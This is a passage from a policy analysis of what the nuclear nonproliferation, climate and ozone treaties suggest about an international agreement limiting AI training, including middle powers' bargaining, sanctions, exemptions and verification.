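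South Africa supported indefinite extension but proposed combining it with a set of principles on disarmament and stronger reviews of whether members were keeping their promises. The conference adopted a package along these lines without a vote, and Indonesia accepted it. South Africa doesn't deserve all the credit, because American diplomats had lobbied hard for the extension. But the South African proposal gave other non-aligned governments a version they could defend at home.

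South Africa's role in the extension is good evidence that a middle-income country can broker a binding agreement. But South Africa brokered between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and the nuclear powers already agreed on the extension. Supporters of AI brokerage expect India or Brazil to bring together two superpowers that want different things, which South Africa did not have to do.

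In hindsight, Indonesia had a point, because members without nuclear weapons gave up their one recurring opportunity to let the treaty lapse and have had little leverage over disarmament since. An additional reason to include a renewal date in an AI agreement is that a limit on the number of operations used in training becomes outdated as methods improve. But each renewal could give hold-outs a new chance to demand concessions.

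### Two Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms than the NPT requires. In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two main ways to make material for a bomb. It also accepted the Additional Protocol. It now has four South Korean-built reactors that supply about a quarter of its electricity, and it buys their fuel abroad.

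Saudi Arabia has refused to make the same promise. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would quickly build a bomb if Iran did. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced that they had finished negotiating a nuclear agreement. Under the terms that the Trump administration described to Congress in early 2026, the agreement could allow enrichment on Saudi soil and would rely on bilateral safeguards instead of requiring the Additional Protocol. The think tank CNAS (2026) used Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Turkey as its three case studies of potential proliferators.

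The Emirates can ask to renegotiate their nuclear agreement with the United States if another state in the region gets better terms from Washington, so a concession to one country can undo another's restraint. The Gulf chip deals carry a similar risk because Saudi Arabia expects the same easing of licences that the Emirates received.

The Emirati bargain worked partly because the country lost little by giving up enrichment. A reactor runs just as well on imported fuel, and its operator can store enough to last for years. A government that gave up training large AI models could still buy access to other countries' models, but a supplier can cut that off overnight, as the United States did in June 2026. Much of the commercial value and expertise in AI also lies in training. Giving it up would therefore be a bigger sacrifice than giving up enrichment, and a supplier would probably have to offer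 more in return, including a credible promise not to withdraw access.

### The promise to disarm

Many non-aligned governments think the nuclear-weapon states have failed to keep their side of the NPT bargain. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria voted for the treaty. Nigeria and Indonesia later ratified it, but Brazil, the first country to sign, had not done so by the end of 2025.

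These three countries had already renounced nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by supporting the ban. Their support shows that they will back strict rules aimed at more powerful states, but the ban has not removed any warheads. A training ban negotiated without the United States and China would have the same weakness.

A four-week NPT review conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two review conferences had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the main obstacle as a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

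Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also identifies the Iran conflict as the primary cause, but suggests that the talks might have failed for another reason without it. Russia, China and Iran even blocked a separate decision to strengthen future reviews, which the United States had proposed with Japan's support.

The five nuclear-weapon states did work together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, according to Flatoff and Kimball. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that negotiators removed or weakened, including one on the urgency of disarmament and another on the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Negotiators also removed a reference to keeping human control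 over nuclear weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement's members had accepted the 1995 package partly because of similar disarmament promises.

Brazil, South Africa, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. They had some success, since most members supported the treaty banning nuclear tests and defeated an American attempt to remove that support from the draft. The NPT remains in force, and its members' legal duties have not changed. But the record gives Brazil and South Africa good reason to distrust an AI agreement in which they restrain themselves now and the superpowers promise to do so later.

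### Selection into the treaty

Most NPT members have never tried to build a bomb, but this doesn't prove that the treaty stopped them. Some governments never wanted nuclear weapons and joined for civilian nuclear technology and a good reputation. Others may have wanted weapons but joined under pressure, then found that inspections or the threat of sanctions made a weapons programme too risky. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that researchers cannot directly observe which governments want weapons, because those that do have good reason to hide it.

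Simply comparing the treaty's members with non-members can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the treaty has no effect. Of 100 states, 80 have little interest in nuclear weapons and a 2% chance of starting a programme, while the other 20 have a 30% chance. If 76 of the uninterested states join and only 4 of the interested ones do, about 3.4% of members will start programmes, compared with 24.4% of non-members. The treaty would appear to reduce the risk by a factor of seven because the uninterested states were more likely to join.

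Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address this problem in a 2016 study that CSIS reviews. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the NPT, given its circumstances. They then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. They also found that membership reduced the chance of acquiring nuclear weapons.

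Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is the strongest statistical evidence that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains its members. Of the 13 earlier quantitative studies it lists, six associated the treaty with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, so a hidden desire for weapons could still distort the result, though the study's tests suggest the distortion would have to be large to reverse the finding. There are also few weapons programmes to study, and historians disagree about when some began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the results.

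Selection would be at least as serious a problem in judging an AI treaty. Nigeria and Indonesia could join a ban on training above 10^26 operations without cancelling any known project. If both complied for ten years, researchers would learn little about whether the treaty had restrained them. The Emirates or India would provide a better test, because either could plausibly want to exceed the limit and be able to.

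### Does civilian technology help weapons programmes?

The NPT offers members technology that could also help them build a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested this danger using data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries that received such assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He also found that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, increased the risk. India's use of a Canadian reactor fits these findings.

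By contrast, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that states running or building nuclear power reactors were not significantly more likely than other states to pursue nuclear weapons. Among states that already had weapons programmes, those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

Miller attributes this to the political effects of a power programme. Foreign companies, inspectors and intelligence agencies come into contact with the country's nuclear industry, so they are more likely to notice a secret weapons project. The government also has more to lose from sanctions, because it needs foreign fuel and equipment. These effects can offset the technical help that a power programme gives a weapons project. The two studies partly measure different things, because Fuhrmann includes many kinds of assistance to countries that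 never built a power reactor. Together they suggest that the conditions attached to technology matter more than whether a country has it.

For AI, this supports selling chips to states such as the Emirates if the sales bring inspections and continued dependence, but not the July 2026 terms, which set no published conditions on training. The technical risk is also higher with chips, because a company that rents them out can start training a large model on the same machines. A state with an ordinary power reactor must still separate plutonium from the spent fuel, usually in a specialised plant that inspectors can watch.

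AI also has a much bigger market. Nuclear exporters sell reactors to a few dozen countries, but banks, hospitals and ministries everywhere want AI. This gives suppliers more to offer, because almost every government values access, but it also makes restrictions harder to maintain. A ban on bomb-making barely affects a country's ordinary businesses, whereas strict controls on general-purpose chips would affect companies that have no interest in dangerous models.

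### When sanctions work

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied a worldwide sample of states from 1950 to 2000 and the cases where the United States imposed sanctions. Since the late 1970s, when US laws made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have mostly failed to halt existing weapons programmes, but states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection have been less likely to start one. Sanctions appear to fail because the threat had already deterred the states with much to lose, so only those with little to lose went ahead and were sanctioned.

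Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the following decades. This fall is consistent with sanctions deterring some countries. Other things also changed over the same period, including more countries joining the NPT, so the count does not establish how much of the fall sanctions caused.

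Some dependent states also gave up nuclear weapons programmes they had already started. Case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan in Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* suggest that a credible threat of sanctions can halt a programme if the government relies on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Another study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, found that the non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting weapons programmes but makes those that already have programmes less likely to give them up. One possible reason is that the states that still pursue weapons are the most determined.

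These findings are a reason to set rules for AI before more states begin training frontier models. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia depend on the United States for chips and defence, so a clear American threat would probably influence them now. It would have less effect once they had working frontier developers and a stock of chips. India depends less on American protection and has already endured decades of nuclear restrictions.

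Threats are also less effective if a state expects to be punished even when it complies. CNAS (2019) argued that Washington had repeatedly punished adversaries, including Libya and Iran, even after they limited their nuclear programmes. When the United States withdrew Fable from all foreigners in June 2026, it likewise penalised them regardless of their governments' conduct.

### Two superpowers on the same side

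Sanctions work better if the target cannot get the same goods from a rival superpower. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the NPT rests on a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither wanted more nuclear-armed states, but each could be tempted to tolerate an ally's bomb, so each restrained the states that depended on it as long as the other did the same. The treaty and its inspections helped them check whether both were keeping to the deal.

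In 1977 a Soviet satellite found a site in the Kalahari Desert that South Africa was preparing for a nuclear test, and the Soviet government told Washington. The United States and its allies then pressed South Africa not to carry out a test. South Africa still built six nuclear weapons, so the US-Soviet cooperation limited what it did in public but did not end the programme.

On this account, the NPT's promises to non-aligned states matter less than they appear to. Governments joined partly because no superpower would support a refusal. India fits this theory only partly. It had close ties to the Soviet Union, which did not force it to join, and it could withstand isolation better than smaller countries could. The theory also does little to explain why Brazil and Argentina began inspecting each other.

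Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), puts more weight on the United States alone. She argues that governments closely tied to the American-led order tend to join new nuclear agreements readily, while others need diplomacy, inducements or pressure. These tools are expensive. Bell (2023) lists alliances, arms transfers, troop deployments and sanctions among those Washington has used to prevent proliferation. Gibbons warns that the regime could weaken along with American power. An AI agreement that relied on American inducements would face that problem from the start, because China can offer non-aligned states chips, open-weight models and membership of WAICO.

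The Quincy Institute notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. So rivalry between the United States and China doesn't rule out an AI agreement. But both superpowers already had large arsenals when they signed the NPT in 1968, and the treaty let them keep those weapons while they asked other countries to forgo their own.

The United States and China do not yet sponsor a common limit on AI, and the halt that Scher and colleagues propose would require much more of both. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) points out that nonproliferation agreements keep dangerous technology away from others, whereas a halt would also stop the superpowers from building it. MIRI therefore prefers to compare its plan to a wartime alliance, such as Britain's with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. That comparison assumes that both governments come to see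 superintelligence as a greater threat than each other.

An AI halt that applied to everyone would avoid India's original objection to the NPT, that it let a few states keep what it denied to the rest. It would also avoid Brazil's complaint that the powerful states had only promised to disarm later. The superpowers would more easily accept an AI version of the NPT that let American and Chinese companies continue, but it would give non-aligned states the same grievance from the start.

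## The climate and ozone record

Poorer countries wanted fossil fuels and refrigerants for ordinary economic growth, because places like banks and hospitals need electricity and cooling. Banks and hospitals have no use for highly enriched uranium, so climate and ozone negotiators faced a problem closer to that of AI than nuclear negotiators did. Most of the same governments took part in both the climate and ozone talks. The ozone treaty has phased out nearly all of the chemicals it first covered, while world carbon dioxide emissions are about two-thirds higher than when the climate talks began.

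### Kyoto and the exempt countries

In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments agreed to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under this principle, every country had a duty to protect the climate, but rich countries should go first because they had produced most of the greenhouse gases already in the air and could best afford to cut emissions. An annex listed the industrialised countries by name. In 1995 the parties agreed that the next treaty would put no new commitments on countries outside that list.

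The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012, according to *Collective Action on Climate Change* (2007). It set no limits for India, China, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia or Singapore.

The exemption gave American opponents their best argument. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) contrasts the Senate's unanimous approval of the ozone treaty with its 95–0 vote, months before the Kyoto conference, against any climate treaty that would bind the United States without binding developing countries in the same period. The United States, which then produced about a quarter of the world's emissions, never ratified the Kyoto treaty. Rich countries can also gain by holding out. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett 2009) notes that once the United States was out, the remaining members eased the limits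 for Canada, Japan and Russia to persuade them to ratify.

Kyoto's penalties were weak too. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. It could avoid this by refusing to join the next period, or by demanding a target so generous that the penalty made no difference. By 2006 Canada's emissions were 28% above its limit. Its government announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and Canada paid no penalty.

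### What the exemption cost

The table gives rounded shares of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement, based on estimates by the Global Carbon Project, a network of researchers. It excludes emissions from deforestation, Brazil's largest source.

| | 1990 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11% | 32% |
| India | 3% | 8% |
| Brazil | 1% | 1% |
| South Africa | 1% | 1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1% | 2% |
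| United States | 23% | 13% |
| European Union (27 members) | 17% | 7% |

The combined share of global emissions from China, India, Brazil and South Africa rose from about 16% to 42%. Between 1990 and 2012, China's yearly emissions grew by roughly 7 billion tonnes, about ten times the yearly cut that all the developed countries together had promised at Kyoto, so even perfect compliance would have achieved little.

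The exemption did not cause all of that growth. China and India would have refused a treaty that capped them in 1997, and any cap they accepted would have left their emissions plenty of room to grow. The average Indian still emits about a seventh as much as the average American. The fixed list was a more avoidable mistake. Negotiators sorted countries by their position in 1992 and included no routine way to move them between groups, so China kept its exemption after it became the largest emitter in 2006. An AI agreement that exempted today's minor AI powers by name would risk the same problem, probably sooner.

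### Four countries at Copenhagen

By the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, rich countries wanted the large developing economies to accept commitments of their own. Brazil, South Africa, India and China, which became known as the BASIC group, had met in Beijing in late November and agreed to defend common positions, and to walk out together if necessary. On the last evening of the conference, President Obama joined a meeting of their four leaders, and the five settled most of what became the Copenhagen Accord with no European leader in the room.

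The four countries got much of what they wanted. Earlier drafts had included a goal of halving world emissions by 2050 and an 80% cut by rich countries, but negotiators dropped both, largely because China objected. Rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, a target they met two years late. The United States wanted outside checks on what developing countries did at home, but the BASIC governments agreed only to "international consultations and analysis" of reports they would write themselves, under guidelines that respected their sovereignty.

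The four countries also made a concession by submitting targets for 2020, which none had done under Kyoto. China and India promised to emit less for each unit of economic output, and Brazil and South Africa promised to stay below their projected emissions. The full conference only "took note" of the accord, because Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected to a text that five leaders had written among themselves.

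Copenhagen is probably the clearest case of large middle-income countries deciding the result of a major negotiation, but it only partly supports the hope that such countries will broker agreements between superpowers. India, Brazil and South Africa helped produce a text that both the United States and China could accept, but they did so as China's partners, and the text was weaker than earlier drafts. The three countries are now less ready to act together with China on AI, since India has stayed out of WAICO.

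### Self-chosen pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended the Copenhagen method to all countries. Each country chooses its own target, submits a new one every five years and reports on its progress. The reporting is compulsory, but there is no penalty for missing the target. Differentiation remained in a looser form, because each government decides what its circumstances allow.

This brought in almost every country. According to a UNFCCC draft, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), 167 parties had submitted new national targets by 18 November 2026. Stiell (2026), the UN's climate chief, wrote in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that without UN-led cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.6°C if governments carry out all their current pledges.

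The comparison gives the UN process too much credit. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries would have become cheaper to some extent without a treaty, and the 2.6°C figure counts promises that governments have not yet kept. The United States, the largest historical emitter, left the agreement for the second time in January 2026, even though its obligations were undemanding. Still, Paris shows that India and China will accept regular reporting under international rules when they set their own targets, which may be the most useful lesson for a scheme for reporting AI incidents.

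### India on coal, the Gulf on oil

The 2021 Glasgow conference produced the first UN climate decision to mention coal. The near-final draft called on countries to speed up the "phase-out" of coal power that lacked carbon capture. Minutes before adoption, India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, proposed "phase down" instead, and the conference accepted it because the alternative was no agreement. Yadav had asked how developing countries could promise to end coal use while they still had poverty to reduce. India then got about 70% of its electricity from coal.

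Both India and China wanted the change, though many accounts blame India. The United States and China had written "phase down" into a joint statement a few days earlier. The following year India proposed extending the phrase to all fossil fuels. About eighty countries supported the idea, but oil exporters helped keep it out of the final text. India seems to have objected to coal, its main fuel, being treated more harshly than the oil and gas that richer countries burn.

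Saudi Arabia has resisted climate agreements more strongly. Since the 1990s it has argued that oil exporters deserve compensation for sales lost to climate policy, and in 2018 it joined the United States, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. When the Emirates hosted the 2023 conference in Dubai, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, urged members to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels. The conference still called on countries to begin "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". The Emirati chairman, who also ran the national oil company, wanted his conference to succeed. This suggests that hosting can move a government somewhat from its usual position, though Saudi Arabia opposed repeating the phrase a year later in Baku.

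### Belém and Antalya

Brazil hosted the 2025 conference in Belém, and Lula asked for a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels. More than eighty countries supported one, but Saudi Arabia, Russia and others did not, and the main decision did not mention fossil fuels. Brazil then promised to write a voluntary roadmap outside the negotiations.

In November 2026 the climate conference in Antalya, which Turkey and Australia presided over jointly, could not agree on any main decision. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya Pact" in the final hours because it lacked clear language on fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries were unhappy that negotiators had made little progress on finance or on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) also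 describes widening rifts over equity and fossil fuels.

Accounts disagree about who was isolated. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a small group blocked the fossil-fuel language and that a majority refused a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out and claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap. They reply that more than a hundred countries did not support it, counting the Arab Group, the African Group, the Like-Minded Developing Countries (a bloc that includes India, China and Saudi Arabia) and parts of other groups.

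Neither count is reliable, because the conference works by consensus and took no vote, the groups overlap, and small island states appeared on both sides. The two sources, one written for the European Parliament and the other for an advocacy network sympathetic to developing countries, agree on the main point, that each side preferred no text to the other's text. Brazil and Turkey, both middle powers with good relations on several sides, hosted in successive years but could not resolve the disagreement.

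Some of the work then moved to smaller groups of countries. In Antalya, about eighty countries signed on to a separate target of getting 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035, and coalitions of willing countries continued with their roadmaps. Such groups can act without the states that refuse to take part, but they cannot restrain those states.

### The ozone treaty's delay, threat and fund

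Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

The protocol required developing countries to make the same cuts, but ten years later. To qualify for the delay, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. Members also had to stop trading these chemicals, and products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it was following the rules anyway, so the ban depended more on a country's conduct than on whether it had signed.

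India and China at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They used few CFCs, but both expected hundreds of millions of families to buy refrigerators, and they did not want to pay Western companies for substitutes to solve a problem that rich countries had caused. If they had industrialised with CFCs, they could have cancelled out much of the members' cuts.

In London in June 1990, the members agreed to end CFC use by 2000 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. They also created a fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. The White House had opposed the fund for months because it feared the fund would set a precedent for climate change, and it gave way only after the text included a statement that the arrangement set no precedent. Rich countries promised $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million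 if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The extra $80 million came to about four cents for each person in India and China. Their governments also won two provisions that may have mattered more. In the London text, the parties acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology, and donors and recipients each got seven seats on the fund's executive committee. India and China had delayed for only a few years, and in return they accepted the same final goal as everyone else.

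The Multilateral Fund began work in 1991. According to its *Pioneering environmental change*, it had allocated $4.5 billion by June 2026, or roughly $130 million a year. IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports that the fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 was its largest ever, at just under $1 billion. For 2027 to 2029, members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years.

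The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty's members, says they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. That figure covers what countries make and use. The amount in the atmosphere falls much more slowly because CFCs last for decades.

Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and researchers later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions fell. Atmospheric measurements now show more emissions of another gas, HFC-23, than countries report. At their November 2026 meeting the members asked for more analysis of this gap but could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations in the Global South.

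### A later timetable for India and the Gulf

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 the world's use of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year. After seven years of talks, members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to phase down HFCs. The cuts listed below come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

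| Group | First limits | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

India wanted time for its growing air-conditioning industry, and the Gulf states argued that the substitutes were unproven in extreme heat. Both got four more years than China before their first limits took effect, but accepted a slightly deeper final cut.

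By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, and almost all had met their first targets. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Part of this fall may be an artefact of how the limits are set. Each country's limit depends on its use in a set of baseline years, which gives it a reason to use more in those years and less afterwards. For most developing countries, the baseline years were 2020 to 2022. For India and the Gulf states, they run from 2024 to the end of 2026, so those countries still have this incentive.

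The same problem could arise with AI. If governments based each country's limit on the chips it owned in some future year, every country would have a reason to buy more before then.

### Barrett's explanation and its rivals

Barrett attributes the two treaties' different results largely to their design. Montreal's cuts were permanent, whereas Kyoto's targets covered only five years, too short to change investment in power stations that last forty years. Montreal limited consumption as well as production, so factories gained less by moving abroad. It also included developing countries from the start.

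Above all, the Montreal Protocol combined payments with a credible threat. Its fund covered poor countries' costs of joining, and its ban on trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members penalized any country that stayed out. Members never had to impose the ban on a major country, but they would have been willing to, because otherwise non-members would have taken over the market.

The Montreal Protocol's payments and trade penalties each needed the other. Barrett argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that payments achieve almost nothing by themselves. In the protocol, they mainly changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts in poorer ones. Trade penalties changed the incentives more, because they made each state prefer to join once enough others had, as in the tipping games described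 earlier.

The Kyoto Protocol had neither a strong threat nor large payments. It could not easily have copied the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, because customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs but cannot tell from a steel bar how much its production emitted. Within a year of the Kyoto conference, Barrett (1998) warned in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* that the treaty might not deliver its promised cuts.

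Rival explanations attribute the treaties' different results to the problems they addressed. Barrett concedes that the conditions for the ozone treaty were unusually favourable. Sandler (2017), in *Environmental cooperation*, points out that the ozone and climate treaties both dealt with a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not it contributes, so that feature alone cannot explain why only the ozone treaty worked.

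Cheap substitutes probably mattered a great deal to the Montreal Protocol. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion, and that the benefits would exceed $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone. Sunstein argues that such calculations explain why Washington led on ozone and refused on climate. They do not explain why India and China joined, since both expected to bear costs early and to suffer less skin cancer than countries with paler populations. Cheap substitutes also threaten countries that sell the old product, even as they win over those that buy it. Saudi Arabia's opposition has not softened, although Stiell reports that over 90% of new renewable power projects now generate electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels.

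It also helped that about twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that the largest of them were well placed to sell the replacements. DuPont, the biggest, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Greenhouse gas emissions also come mostly from a handful of countries, so the number of states is not the main obstacle to a climate agreement. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, stressed that a much broader set of activities causes climate change than causes ozone depletion. A government can close a few chemical plants far more easily than it can change how people travel, heat their homes and grow food.

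Clear science is the weakest of the rival explanations. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two weeks before scientists announced the first results of the flights that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. The firmer evidence helps explain why members tightened the treaty in 1990, but not why they signed it. Climate scientists have agreed on the main facts for more than twenty years, but their agreement has not produced a treaty with penalties.

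HFCs offer a partial test of treaty design because both Kyoto and Montreal came to cover them. Kyoto's members were supposed to limit HFCs, but Barrett notes that their combined emissions of HFCs and two related groups of gases rose by 10% between 1990 and 2006, more than any other greenhouse gas. In 2009 he proposed a phase-out modelled on Montreal, and world use began to fall after Montreal's Kigali Amendment. The different results for the same chemicals support Barrett's emphasis on design. But better substitutes had reached the market by 2016, so the comparison does not isolate the treaty's effect.

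The behaviour of individual states supports the same conclusion. Saudi Arabia has resisted limits on fossil fuels for thirty years, but accepted a limit on HFCs in return for a few more years to meet it. India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until its members offered money, but joined Kyoto, which put no limit on its emissions. What governments do depends mostly on what they would give up under a treaty and what they can get for joining it, so it is a mistake to treat some as generally cooperative and others as generally obstructive.

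### Bargainers and blockers

Some hold-outs wanted better terms for reaching a goal, and others wanted to stop the goal itself. The table sorts the main cases.

| Hold-outs | What they wanted | What happened to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| India and China on CFCs, 1987–1992 | Money, technology and a say over the fund | Survived, with a later date |
| India, Pakistan and the Gulf states on HFCs, 2016 | More time | Survived, with a later date |
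| India on coal, 2021 | A weaker verb | Weakened |
| Saudi Arabia and others on fossil fuels, 2024–2026 | No mention of the goal | Dropped from the texts |
| The EU, the UK and vulnerable states, 2026 | A clearer mention of the goal | No agreed text |

A practical test is whether any realistic offer would persuade the state to accept the same final goal. India and China passed this test in 1990. Saudi Arabia fails it on oil because no group of donors would replace its income from oil exports, which exceeded $200 billion in 2024, over forty times what the ozone fund has allocated in 35 years. So blocking is partly bargaining for more money than anyone will pay.

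On AI, most middle-income countries look more like India in 1990 than like Saudi Arabia today. Nigeria and Indonesia earn nothing from training frontier models, and their governments ask mainly for computing power, skills and models. The Emirates are harder to place because they want to earn money from data centres, but a data centre can serve customers without training anything that a treaty would forbid. The United States and China, whose companies sell the models, have the most to lose from a limit on training, which puts them in the position that oil exporters hold in climate talks.

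### Which conditions AI meets

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists three conditions behind the Montreal Protocol's success: scientific consensus on the danger, identifiable alternatives, and economic arrangements that addressed who bore the costs. It adds that AI develops faster than the climate problem did, involves more diverse actors, and has more immediate effects on competition. The next table applies a slightly longer list of conditions to a cap on training.

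| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Cap on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitutes | For most uses | Increasingly, for electricity | Smaller models, for many tasks |
| Few producers | Yes | No | Yes at 10^26 operations, no at 10^24 |
| Agreement on the danger | Soon after signing | Yes | No |
| Measurement without a state's consent | Air samples | Air samples and satellites | Only of large data centres |
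| Something members can refuse to sell | The chemicals | Little | Chips and chipmaking machines |
| Payments that could cover the loss | Yes | Not for oil exporters | For inspections, not for lost AI profits |

AI compares most favorably with ozone on trade, because members of a chip-producing coalition could withhold something that outsiders cannot make, which is a stronger threat than the one in the Montreal Protocol. Banning the products of forbidden AI would be much harder. The ozone negotiators had planned to ban not only goods containing CFCs but also goods made with them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. Experts concluded that the second ban was not practicable because the finished products carried no trace of CFCs. Software or a drug design from a forbidden model would carry no trace of the model either. Members could refuse to buy direct access to such a model, as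 Scher and colleagues propose, but could not easily refuse everything that people made with it.

The largest disadvantage of an AI agreement compared with the ozone agreement is that violations are harder to measure. Scientists in another country detected illegal CFC-11 emissions from China without asking its permission, because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample. A data centre releases nothing that would reveal a forbidden training run in the same way.

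A delayed schedule would also work less well for AI than it did for ozone. Giving India and China ten extra years did limited harm to the ozone layer, because damage accumulates gradually and each tonne of a chemical does the same harm wherever it is emitted. If training methods improve threefold each year, the slowest rate that Barnett cites, then after ten years a training run of 10^26 operations would achieve what takes about 6 × 10^30 today. A country with a ten-year exemption could then train something far more dangerous than the models the cap was meant to prevent. If one such model is enough for a catastrophe, exempting any capable state defeats the purpose of the cap.

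Delays make more sense for duties that take money and skill. Kenya or Nigeria could have several years to set up a testing institute or an incident-reporting office, while the limit on training would apply to every country from the start.

The ozone fund's model also suits these duties reasonably well, because accountants can estimate the cost of an evaluation laboratory or a set of inspections, much as the fund's staff estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Nobody can estimate what a country loses by not training a model that might have transformed its economy. The sums need not be large by the AI industry's standards. The ozone fund's total allocations since 1991 are less than half of what Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in three months of 2026.

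A serious accident might still produce wider agreement that AI is dangerous, as the ozone hole did for CFCs. A company that sold safer systems might also come to support limits that shut out its rivals, as DuPont eventually did. So far the leading developers have no replacement product that would let them profit from a cap.

### The climate convention as a template

People who propose institutions for AI have borrowed more from the climate talks than from the ozone treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, among the common models for new AI bodies. The UN's scientific panel on AI already resembles the IPCC, which is easy to copy because governments only have to receive and approve its reports.

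Chinese authors have gone further and adopted the climate convention's division of duties. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) was published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and most contributors belong to Chinese universities, companies and state bodies. The paper objects that developing countries bear heavy compliance costs for AI rules they barely influenced. It proposes setting each country's duties by its level of development, technology and capacity to govern, and cites common but differentiated responsibilities as the precedent. Frontier developers would be responsible for assessing and managing the risks of their models, and affected people and countries would have a right to supervise them.

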